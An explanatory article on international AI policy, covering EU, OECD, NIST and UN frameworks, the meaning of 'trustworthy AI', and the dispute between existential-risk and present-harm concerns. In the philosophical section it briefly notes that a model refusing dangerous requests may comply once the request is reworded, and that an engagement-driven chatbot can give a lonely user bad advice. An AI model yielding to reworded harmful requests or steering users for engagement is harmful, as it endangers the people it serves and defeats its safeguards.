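# Trustworthiness, risk management, and the dispute over existential risk and present-day harm in international AI policy

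## Who makes international AI policy, and what is in dispute

International AI policy consists of the principles, standards, treaties and laws with which governments and international organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). It is roughly a decade old. The people who write it usually describe their aim as "trustworthy" AI, meaning AI that meets a published list of requirements such as robustness, fairness and accountability. They describe their method as "risk management", in which someone identifies possible harms, estimates how likely and severe they are, reduces them, and decides whether what remains is acceptable.

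Two disputes recur in international AI policy. The first is about what the official terms "trustworthy" and "risk management" commit anybody to, and whether they prevent harm or mostly reassure people. The second is about whether policy should deal first with the possible loss of humanity's future to very capable AI or with the harm that AI already does in war, welfare, policing and work.

### The forums

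No single body makes international AI policy. The European Union (EU), with 27 member states, can pass laws that bind companies directly, as it did with its AI Act of 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, cannot bind companies, but it publishes principles, definitions and reports that governments borrow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance. Companies and officials well outside the US use its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafts treaties.

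All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) have a vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations. The Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member, has 15 members, and five of them (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) hold a veto. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, is a separate forum for weapons, and its parties restrict or ban particular weapons by adding protocols to it. Governments have also held a series of AI summits since November 2023, starting at Bletchley Park in England. Ministers meet company executives at these summits, and most of the governments present sign a declaration.

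The choice of forum can determine the outcome of a dispute, because forums decide by different rules. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The next month, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews'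 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Soft law and binding law

Those diplomats left open what legal force the future text would have, a question that comes up in nearly every forum. Soft law consists of principles, declarations and standards that guide conduct without being legally binding. A company that ignores the OECD's principles, for example, breaks no law. A statute binds people and companies, and regulators and courts enforce it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and it usually applies to companies only once those states make rules of their own.

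Governments have decent reasons for choosing soft law. Officials can draft it quickly and revise it when the technology changes, and states that would refuse a treaty will often sign a declaration. Soft law can also become binding, for instance when a legislature writes a voluntary standard into a statute or a ministry requires its suppliers to comply with one. Until then, any party can drop a commitment it finds inconvenient.

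A binding treaty is not guaranteed to have effect either, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows. The Council of Europe (2026) describes this framework convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. A signature mainly expresses support. To become a full party, a state must also ratify the treaty, which often requires parliamentary approval. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed only one ratification, by the EU, dated 15 May. Because the EU is not a member state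 of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is binding in form but so far mostly symbolic in operation. A government that signs can claim to support the world's first binding AI treaty without changing much at home. Jimoh does not dismiss the signatures as empty, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of what it has signed. Governments also have a reason to hesitate beyond slow parliamentary procedure, since once the AI treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will start to interpret it and monitor how each party carries it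 out.

Even then, the convention's effect on companies would vary by country, because each party can choose how to deal with private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

### Framing

A text that cannot compel anybody must get much of its effect from wording that changes how officials, companies and the public think about a problem. The standard term for this is framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that many later writers use. Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, which promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, in which reporters picked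 out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be aggressors, and pointed to US support for the other side as the solution.

If the software a company uses to rank job applicants places women below equally qualified men, a critic may describe this as an ethical wrong. The women are then victims of discrimination, the employer and the vendor are to blame, and the natural remedy is to stop using the tool and compensate the people it kept out of work. An engineer may describe the same thing as a quality defect that arose because the vendor trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The remedy is then to get better data, retrain the model and test it properly before release. A compliance officer may describe it as a managed risk, listed in a register alongside data leaks and outages with an estimate of its likelihood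 and severity. The remedy is then to reduce the estimated risk, monitor it, and keep using the software once the remaining risk is acceptable.

These descriptions start from the same facts and don't contradict one another, so a sensible law might draw on all of them. But each leaves something out. Describing the problem as a defect implies that nobody owes the rejected applicants anything. Describing it as a risk to be managed lets a compliance officer complete the risk register without asking whether software should rank applicants at all. Calling it discrimination, even if the charge is just, doesn't tell the engineer what to change. Entman considers what a frame omits as important as what it includes, because people who are given only one interpretation will mostly reason within it.

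He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that wording can change decisions. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described this way, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by how many people would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of nobody and a two-thirds chance of all 600), only 22 per cent did.

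A single term can also carry a frame. Entman takes this point from the sociologist William Gamson, whose example is "affirmative action." In their account, once such a term is in general use, anyone who picks a different one risks sounding less credible or not being understood. "Trustworthy AI" may have a similar status in policy circles, though neither Entman nor Gamson tested this comparison.

Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced any reader, because readers bring beliefs of their own. A person answering one survey question is also less able to resist a frame than a ministry lawyer who has a week to prepare, a brief and an opponent across the table. To show that a frame changed policy, a researcher has to look at what governments did afterwards. Cheung (2025) attempts this for the UK in *Generative AI, generating crisis*. He concludes that the British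 government shifted its approach to AI governance in response to a sense of crisis, and a frame of threat to humanity, that followed the release of generative AI models (systems that produce text and images) in late 2022 and early 2023.

### Governance as the answer to controversy

*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful study of framing in early AI policy. The team collected 49 documents from the EU, the US and international bodies in those regions, published between 2016, when the first AI policy documents appeared, and the end of 2018. Governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups wrote the documents. Six members of the team coded the relevant passages to identify what policymakers said was wrong and how they proposed to fix it.

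The documents presented concentrated power as the problem. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wrote that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of AI development. Other documents in the set warned of growing inequality and of people with no say over the systems that affect them. The proposed remedy was "governance", which the documents hardly ever defined. In practice it meant a more active state and a more involved public. The state would promote AI, fund it and ease its spread, but also guarantee safety, mediate between interests and bring citizens into the debate. Ulnicane and colleagues interpret this accumulation of roles as an attempt to appeal to both sides of the controversy, with promotion for people who hope for the benefits and guarantees for people who fear the harms.

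Policymakers had even higher hopes for public participation. They expected it to reduce bias, widen the range of people who build AI and keep development in line with what society needs. They said little about the familiar difficulties: consultation costs a lot, people with different values may never agree, and organised interests can capture the process. Ulnicane and colleagues point to the 52-member expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The European Commission recruited its members by open selection, but industry representatives largely dominated the group.

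The study acknowledges that it examined rhetoric rather than conduct, covered only documents available in English, and may have missed some. Its selection rules matter more for the present subject. They excluded ethics guidelines and documents about AI in a single sector, which would exclude a paper devoted to weapons. The study also notes that governments could have addressed AI within their health or climate policies instead of writing AI strategies. This is a fair point, but the 49 documents are all AI strategies, so they cannot show how often governments did so.

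Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, examined the first international responses to ChatGPT, which made generative AI widely available in late 2022: the "Hiroshima process" of the G7 group of large industrial democracies, a set of OECD reports, and the summit at Bletchley Park. She found that the emphasis had narrowed, with officials now presenting governance mostly as risk management. A few developed countries dominated the discussion, and the public had a small part in it. Ulnicane coined the term "governance fix" for this, after the "technological fix", in which engineers offer a device as a quick answer to a social problem. She judges these responses by the standards of Responsible Innovation, a school of thought that wants the public to help decide what a technology is for. Readers who think governments should only prevent harm, and leave purposes to buyers and sellers, will find less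 to object to in what she describes.

### Where the two disputes meet

Ulnicane writes in *Governance fix for generative AI?*, her short summary of that work, that because the initiatives of 2023 concentrated on risk, they also framed the public debate largely as one between existential and immediate risks. That debate was still going on in September 2026. Portfolio describes researchers, executives and politicians warning of global catastrophe and even human extinction, and other experts replying that the panic is exaggerated and hides existing problems, such as discriminatory algorithms, opaque decisions, deepfakes and market concentration.

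People focused on existential risk and people focused on present-day harm have to work with the same official frameworks, and a framework's vocabulary and scope determine which harms its users will look for. The scope of the EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems built or used exclusively for military purposes, so an official applying it will examine a hiring tool but not purely military software that proposes targets for an air strike.

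Vocabulary also influences the dispute, though less visibly. Risk management calls for estimates of likelihood and severity. An auditor can make those estimates for a hiring tool by examining past applications, but nobody has a record of past human extinctions to count from. People who worry about extinction can therefore reasonably complain that the method suits familiar product failures better than unprecedented ones. People who worry about present-day harm have a different complaint. A welfare claimant may object to having a machine judge her case at all, however accurate it is, and a form that records only the machine's error rate has no place for her objection.

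## Trustworthy AI in policy documents

Officials tried several labels for the AI they wanted before many of them settled on "trustworthy". Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, traces the main ones. "Ethical AI" was among the earliest, and was so loose that some people could take it to mean a machine that behaves morally. The UN's telecommunications agency used "AI for good" for AI that helps meet the UN's development goals. Researchers promoted "beneficial AI" at a conference in Asilomar, California, and companies liked "responsible AI", which describes the conduct of developers more than the properties of their systems. An inspector could not tell from any of these labels what to check. Stix judges that the EU was the first government body to tie its preferred term to clear, verifiable requirements, and that in 2022 it was still the only one.

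### Drafting the EU guidelines

The term comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018 to write voluntary ethics guidelines. According to Ulnicane and colleagues, industry had too much weight in the 52-member group. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that academics, trade unions and consumer organisations also had seats, and that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no interest could impose its views on the rest. This partly answers the criticism, but consensus would also have let companies' representatives hold out against wording they disliked.

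The AI HLEG had nine months for its work and met nine times. Its December 2018 draft called trustworthy AI "our north star" and gave it two components: AI should respect fundamental rights, existing regulation and core values, and it should be technically robust. More than 500 commenters responded during a six-week consultation. Many complained that the first component mixed law and ethics. If voluntary guidelines present obeying the law as part of an ideal, a company may conclude that obeying the law is voluntary too. Some critics suspected ethics washing, the use of ethical language to avoid or delay binding rules.

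A small legal task force within the group revised the text to remove that impression. Under the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Ethical means that it follows ethical principles and values on top of the law. Robustness is both technical and social, because well-meant systems can also do harm. The final text also extended the term to the people and processes around a system, which addressed some critics' objection that trust belongs only between people.

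Smuha rejects the charge of ethics washing. She argues that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and that in a second document, published in June 2019, the same group urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. Later events mostly support her. Stix found that the obligations in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act closely match the guidelines' requirements, and Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, notes that the first recital of the final Act lists trustworthy AI among the Act's aims. The guidelines served as an early model for binding law and did not prevent it. They may still have delayed it, but Smuha, writing in 2019, could not have known either way.

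The group disagreed most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Smuha reports that members argued about AGI until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that somebody should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree that AGI was one. Both sides often included members from industry, academia and civil society. Members also disagreed over "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out. The published text instead has a section of "critical concerns", including covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons.

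The rest of the guidelines starts with four principles that draw on human-rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reached its result. The group derived seven requirements from these principles and wrote questions for developers to answer about each one. It had hoped to test the questions on real systems before publication but ran out of time. Companies and other organisations tested them in the second half of 2019, and a revised self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020.

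### Three lists compared

The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, about six weeks after the EU guidelines, and revised them in May 2024. NIST published its framework in January 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats NIST's seven characteristics as the baseline for what Americans mean by trustworthy AI.

| Subject | EU guidelines (2019) | OECD principles (2024 version) | NIST framework (2023) |
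|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and protection from failure or attack | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Part of the principle on human rights | No heading |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of the principle on human rights | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
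| Equal treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of the principle on human rights | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No heading |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Legality | A separate component, "lawful" | Part of the principle on human rights | No heading |

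Of the three lists, only the EU's makes human oversight a separate requirement. According to the European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), accountability includes accessible redress for people harmed by a system, and well-being extends to future generations and other living beings. Under the guidelines, Smuha explains, developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off between two requirements.

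The OECD's list is broader than the other two and closer to economic policy, and it offers engineers less that they can test. It includes internationally recognised labour rights and the reduction of inequality, and a second set of recommendations, addressed to governments, covers research, skills and cooperation. The 2024 revision added safeguards that allow people to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, and gave more attention to misinformation and the environment.

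NIST's list suits engineers best. It begins with validity, which means evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, and NIST treats this as the basis for the other characteristics. Several definitions come from international technical standards. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) quotes the one for reliability, "the ability of an item to perform as required without failure" for a given time under given conditions. The EU guidelines also cover accuracy and reliability, but under a broader heading. NIST has no heading for legality or for effects on society, although its framework discusses harm to communities and the environment elsewhere.

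### A welfare-fraud system under each list

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score 100,000 claims for likely fraud, 1,000 of which are fraudulent. The software catches 800 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. It has classified almost 95 per cent of all claims correctly, yet about 86 per cent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The agency stops payments to everyone flagged while its investigators review the cases.

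An official working from the EU guidelines would first check that social-security, data-protection and discrimination law allow the agency to use software to score claimants for fraud. For human oversight, she would check whether caseworkers can overrule a score and have time to do so. She would also examine the software's error rates and what happens if it fails (robustness), and the records the agency feeds into it (privacy). Transparency requires that claimants learn that software scored them and get an explanation they can follow. To assess fairness, she would compare false flags among groups such as migrants and single parents with those among other claimants. To assess well-being, she would ask whether eligible people now avoid claiming. Accountability requires an audit and a quick way to restore payments. Under the rule on trade-offs, the agency should drop the design if it cannot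 catch fraud this way without leaving thousands of honest families short of money.

The OECD principles lead to many of the same checks, with some differences in emphasis. They treat the claimant's ability to challenge a result as part of transparency, so the agency owes her plain information about the factors behind her score. Since 2024 they have also called for a way to override or decommission the software. The principle on inclusive growth is relevant because all the errors fall on people with low incomes. But the principles include no instruction to abandon a design when its aims conflict.

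NIST's characteristics are the most useful for finding out what the software measures. A developer who trained it on past investigations may have taught it to predict whom investigators suspected rather than who committed fraud. A validity check would look for that mistake, and a reliability check would show whether the software still performs well when benefit rules change. Under NIST's definition of safety, quoted by Probasco and colleagues, a system should not endanger life, health or property. An agency that took this definition seriously would have to count missed rent and missed medicine. It could also read safety more narrowly and concentrate on accuracy, in which case none of the seven characteristics would lead it to ask whether stopping payments on suspicion is lawful.

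### How the term lost its requirements

A government that adopts the word "trustworthy" doesn't have to adopt any of these checks. This is the main worry in Stix's history, which compares the word's spread to the game of telephone, where little of a sentence is left after players whisper it from one to the next. The word also had several meanings from the start. "Trustworthy AI" can refer to technology that deserves trust or to technology that its users merely perceive as trustworthy, and advertising can create that perception even when the technology doesn't deserve trust. No law governs who may use the label. Stix argues that without the requirements, nobody can hold a government or a company to its promise, because it can always say that it meant something less.

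She found that the OECD's 2019 text matches many but not all of the EU's requirements. Later that year, the G20, a group of large economies, issued principles that use the term "trustworthy AI" without defining it and refer readers to the OECD. When the EU and the US pledged in 2021 to develop trustworthy AI together, their joint statement also referred to the OECD but not to the EU's own guidelines.

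Stix compared official US documents from before and after the EU draft of December 2018. None of the earlier documents used the term "trustworthy AI", while several from 2019 onwards did. She admits that this does not prove the EU influenced them, since American officials may have chosen the word independently. The same caution applies to the OECD, whose experts worked at the same time as the EU's. Stix is too harsh in saying that President Trump's executive order of December 2020 on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies never gives the term concrete content. The order sets out nine principles for agencies, including accuracy, security and accountability, although it doesn't present them as a definition.

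On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The US proposed it, more than 120 states co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and it describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. A state can endorse this whole list without giving anything up. The resolution encourages governments to develop safeguards, tests and audits, but sets no threshold that the welfare-fraud software could fail. The 193 member states probably could not have agreed on anything more exact, and diplomats can still cite the text when they challenge one another.

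Chinese official texts tend to pair trustworthiness with control. Stix points to the ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021, which include a norm on "controllability and trustworthiness" but do not use the phrase "trustworthy AI" or mention the EU. Under this norm, people may refuse an AI service, stop using it at any time or shut the system down, and AI must always remain under human control. As written, this goes further than the EU's requirement of human oversight. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, also calls for trustworthy technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. These texts do not specify whether control belongs to the user, the company or the state.

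### Shared words in policy and research

If Stix is right, documents that share the vocabulary should differ in their details. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) examined the details of ten government documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US. Six terms appeared consistently in all five countries' documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

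The documents define these terms differently, and the differences would affect the wrongly flagged claimant. Canadian policy treats fairness as procedural, so she would have a right to be heard and to know the reasons for the decision. British guidance says she should be able to discuss the decision with a competent human. In Japan she would get an explanation "case by case". US guidance promises explanations to users and to "others, as appropriate", which might not include her. Only Canada and the UK specify which official is accountable for a government agency's AI.

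*Trust Issues* found broad agreement despite this variation and concluded that the differences could be overcome. An earlier CSET article by the same Georgetown team, on the same comparison, judged the variation large enough to affect whether countries can share technology and make their systems work together. The two findings are compatible if the first is about principles and the second is about applying them, which is what matters to the claimant. The five countries are close allies that had all signed up to the OECD principles, so a sample that included China would have been a harder test of agreement.

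The other half of the study compares policy with research. Toney-Wails and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, mostly from NIST's framework. They found 322,209 papers that contained at least one keyword. Reliability was the most common, with 14,812 papers in 2021. Accountability, one of the most common terms in the policy documents, was the least common, with 276. Explainability, fairness and transparency also ranked near the bottom.

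Keyword counts overstate some of this and understate some of it, so the team read the 50 most-cited papers of 2021 for each keyword. About a third of the reliability papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the papers on "bias" were about a technical component of algorithms rather than discrimination. Most of the accountability papers discussed the concept or its importance without proposing a way to achieve it in a particular case, as Probasco and colleagues noted in their earlier report on the same data. The welfare agency could therefore have drawn on a large literature about making its software more reliable, but very little about deciding who is accountable for a wrongful flag. Coverage of accountability may have improved since. None of 11 leading AI conferences mentioned it in their calls for papers in 2019, but six did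 in 2023.

### Forty-seven international documents

In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, Qiu and Cheng (2026), legal scholars at Zhejiang University in China, use a wider sample of 47 documents from governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups. Most are soft law, and the latest is from 2024. They left out the EU's AI Act because its length would have distorted the comparison. Using software that counts words and the words that occur near them, they sorted the documents' values into ten groups. Safety ranked first, followed by human-centricity and fairness, and trustworthiness ranked eighth.

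"Trustworthy" is among the words that most distinguish these documents from ordinary American English, so it is characteristic of the genre even though it ranks low among the values counted. The ranking also depends on which words the researchers put in each group. Their safety group, which ranks first with 2,410 occurrences, has nine search terms, including "protect" and "protection". They report that "protection" most often occurs near "data" and "privacy", so some of the occurrences counted as safety are really about privacy.

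The analysis of particular passages is more persuasive than the ranking. "Safety" and "security" each appear in more than three-quarters of the documents, but "security" appears most often with "national", and "safety" with "function". A defence ministry and an engineer could both welcome a call for safe and secure AI and expect different things from it. Thirty-four documents discuss bias, mostly as something to avoid, but few give a usable criterion for judging that it is absent. Many call for human control, while a standard from the engineering body IEEE defines an intelligent system as one that can perform tasks with little or no human intervention.

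Qiu and Cheng also note that the documents tend to use nouns such as "protection" rather than verbs such as "protect". A verb normally has a subject, so the drafter must say who protects whom. With a noun, everyone can agree before anyone has accepted the duty. They conclude that this produces superficial consensus and weakens enforcement. The conclusion about consensus follows from their texts, but they did not study enforcement, and a vague principle can still gain force if a court or regulator later defines it precisely.

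### US policy after January 2025

Trump's first administration had helped spread the term "trustworthy AI", and President Biden's put it at the centre of federal policy. An executive order of October 2023 included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title, and the US used the same three adjectives at the UN General Assembly five months later. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he issued a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal and called for systems free from "ideological bias". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

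NIST's framework remained in place, but in July 2025 the White House used America's AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan set no deadline. None of these subjects is one of the seven characteristics, so NIST could comply fully and keep every heading. The text under the headings would change, especially under fairness, where the 2023 version mentions equality and equity. An auditor of the welfare software might still have to look for harmful bias but would have less guidance on whose treatment to compare.

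An executive order issued alongside the plan required federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Action Plan itself still requires AI tools to be "trustworthy", in a passage about keeping them free of ideological bias.

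## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy

The EU, OECD and NIST lists all use "trustworthy" to describe software. Some philosophers argue that the word does not apply, because trust is the wrong attitude to take towards software, however well it works.

### The argument from betrayal

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, directs the argument at the EU guidelines. In outline:

1. Trusting differs from relying. A person can betray those who trust her, but a person or thing can only disappoint those who merely rely on it.
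2. Only an agent with goodwill or commitments towards others can betray them.
3. AI systems have neither.
4. So an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy.

The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Ryan cites, argued in 1986 that trust involves counting on another person's goodwill, which is why its failure can amount to betrayal. Ryan gives the examples of a lift that breaks down, a computer that won't start, and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. A person may be cross about these, but it would be odd to feel betrayed, as he rightly would if a friend gave away his secret. Ryan also borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Women who know his reasons can rely on him, but they don't trust him.

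Some theorists hold what Ryan calls the rational account, in which trusting somebody just means predicting that they will do what one hopes, whatever their motives. AI can meet that standard, since users may be confident in a competent system and vulnerable if it fails. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, because it would make the sexist employer trustworthy. He adds that prediction cannot explain amnesties and peace treaties, in which people trust those who have broken their trust before. The employer is the better example, because governments that sign peace treaties often also insist on inspectors and penalties, which are precautions against a party they don't trust.

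The remaining accounts require more of the trusted party. The affective account requires her to have goodwill and to be moved by the thought that somebody is counting on her. The normative account requires her to understand what she owes the other person and to be someone who can fairly be blamed if she fails. Ryan argues that AI meets neither set of requirements, because nothing matters to it and because the people who build and use it remain responsible for what it does. He also worries about the practical effect of calling a self-driving car trustworthy. If faulty software causes a crash, the manufacturer would probably like to blame the car, and describing the car as trustworthy makes that easier.

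The weakest premise today is that AI has no commitments. Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, but companies now sell chatbots and agents that handle a wide range of tasks and produce fluent talk about feelings. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, offer a version of the argument that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. A person's steady good behaviour is some evidence of character, which helps others predict what she will do in unfamiliar situations. The same behaviour in an AI agent, they argue, is not reliable evidence of anything similar. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests may comply once somebody rewords them. This premise is easier to defend than Ryan's, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody yet has good grounds to trust an AI system, and leaves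 open whether anybody ever could.

Another objection is that ordinary English already calls things trustworthy. People speak of trustworthy products, trustworthy data and trusty swords without implying that these things care about anyone. This usage makes "trustworthy AI" acceptable English, but not necessarily a good term for international policy. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains that the term for trust in the Confucian tradition is *xìn*, a virtue of people that mainly concerns keeping one's word. Extending *xìn* to software is less natural than extending "trustworthy" in English.

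Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but that loses some of the meaning, because software can discriminate reliably. *Keep Trusting* proposes that trust in AI and trust between people are separate concepts with a shared core, and that "trustworthy AI" should capture the ethical choices in how people design and use a system. This is a decent reason to keep the term, provided that whoever uses it says which choices they mean.

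### Five meanings in one phrase

Few people who use the phrase do so. Stix identifies five meanings that it conflates. It can refer to technology that functions properly and safely, that deserves the trust of the people who use or encounter it, that those people see as trustworthy, that they experience as trustworthy, or that deserves everybody's trust. The difference between seeing technology as trustworthy and experiencing it as trustworthy is presumably the difference between a considered judgement and a feeling.

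These meanings mostly agree for an airliner. A plane that meets strict safety standards functions safely, which is nearly all that deserving trust could mean for a machine, and it protects everyone on board to much the same degree. Judgement and experience can still differ, since a nervous passenger may study the accident statistics and judge the plane safe, yet feel no trust in it. But as Stix notes, people seldom call a plane trustworthy. They rely on the tests it has passed, and if they trust anybody, they trust the people who carried out those tests.

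A doctor can perform well without deserving trust. A surgeon may operate flawlessly but recommend unnecessary operations because she wants the fees. Patients can also distrust a doctor who deserves their trust, such as a blunt one who cares about their interests. A doctor who listens carefully to men but dismisses women's pain deserves the trust of only some patients.

The meanings of "trustworthy" differ most for chatbots, so a vendor can demonstrate that its chatbot is trustworthy in one sense and advertise it as trustworthy in another. A chatbot designed to keep people talking can function exactly as intended and still give a lonely user bad advice. Its replies are just as courteous and fluent when they are wrong, so she learns little about its accuracy from using it. She may confide in it even though she knows it makes mistakes. If the developer tested it mostly in English, an Amharic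 speaker may get a worse product under the same label.

Stix suggests, among other things, writing "trustworthy AI™" for systems that meet all the EU's original requirements. She also cites ALLAI, an organisation founded by three members of the EU expert group. When the Commission's draft AI Act mentioned scoring the "trustworthiness" of people, ALLAI objected that the word was too vague in that context. Stix asks why the term should be used to evaluate a technology if nobody can measure the trustworthiness of a person.

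### The people behind the system

The main reply to the philosophers is that "trustworthy" properly describes the developers who build a system, the organisations that deploy it and the regulators who oversee it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public views on an AI tool for use in childbirth, accepts that only moral agents can be trustworthy. It treats everyday talk of trustworthy technology as an indirect way of stating a belief about the people and processes behind the technology.

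Ryan accepts this. The EU guidelines name three objects of trust: the technology, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical system around it. He disputes only the claim about the technology. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, two philosophers who think that people can trust networks containing AI, point out that an airline passenger may resent the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that if the passenger's attitude is towards the company and not its parts, then trust in a network containing AI is not trust in the software, which is only one part of the network.

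If trustworthy AI means AI from trustworthy people, somebody has to assess those people, and the three policy lists cover little of this. Most of their headings describe a system, its data or its effects. Accountability comes closest, because it covers audits and redress. But no heading calls for finding out whether a vendor has hidden earlier failures, whether its auditor depends on it for fees, or whether the regulator has enough staff to check either of them. Research has much the same gap, and *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of work on trust in healthcare AI, found that 66 of 82 papers did not consider the surrounding social and technical system.

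Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems go through a conformity assessment by the provider or an outside body, and the EU presents the result as a mark of trustworthiness. This comes close to equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis argues that users still have to trust the providers and the assessors. He found no definition of trust anywhere in the EU's regulatory framework, and he calls its reasoning slightly circular.

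How much this matters depends on enforcement. The employer in Potter's example isn't trustworthy, but his staff can rely on him as long as courts punish discrimination. A welfare claimant doesn't need a software vendor's goodwill either, if a regulator can fine the vendor and a court can quickly restore her payments. Under voluntary guidelines she has no such protection and has to trust the vendor. Evidence about the vendor's character would be most useful to her then, but voluntary frameworks collect little of it.

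### Red lines and ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the EU expert group, shared the philosophical objection. In an April 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. He added that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government better at behaving unethically.

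Metzinger's political complaint was about the "red lines". *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with him and other members about how the group worked. The group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft the red lines. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and the final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". It lists most of the subjects as "critical concerns" but does not prohibit them.

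In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 group members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta count lobbying associations as industry along with companies, which gives 26 industry members, half the group. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who was also a member, told them that industry members played down the risks. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

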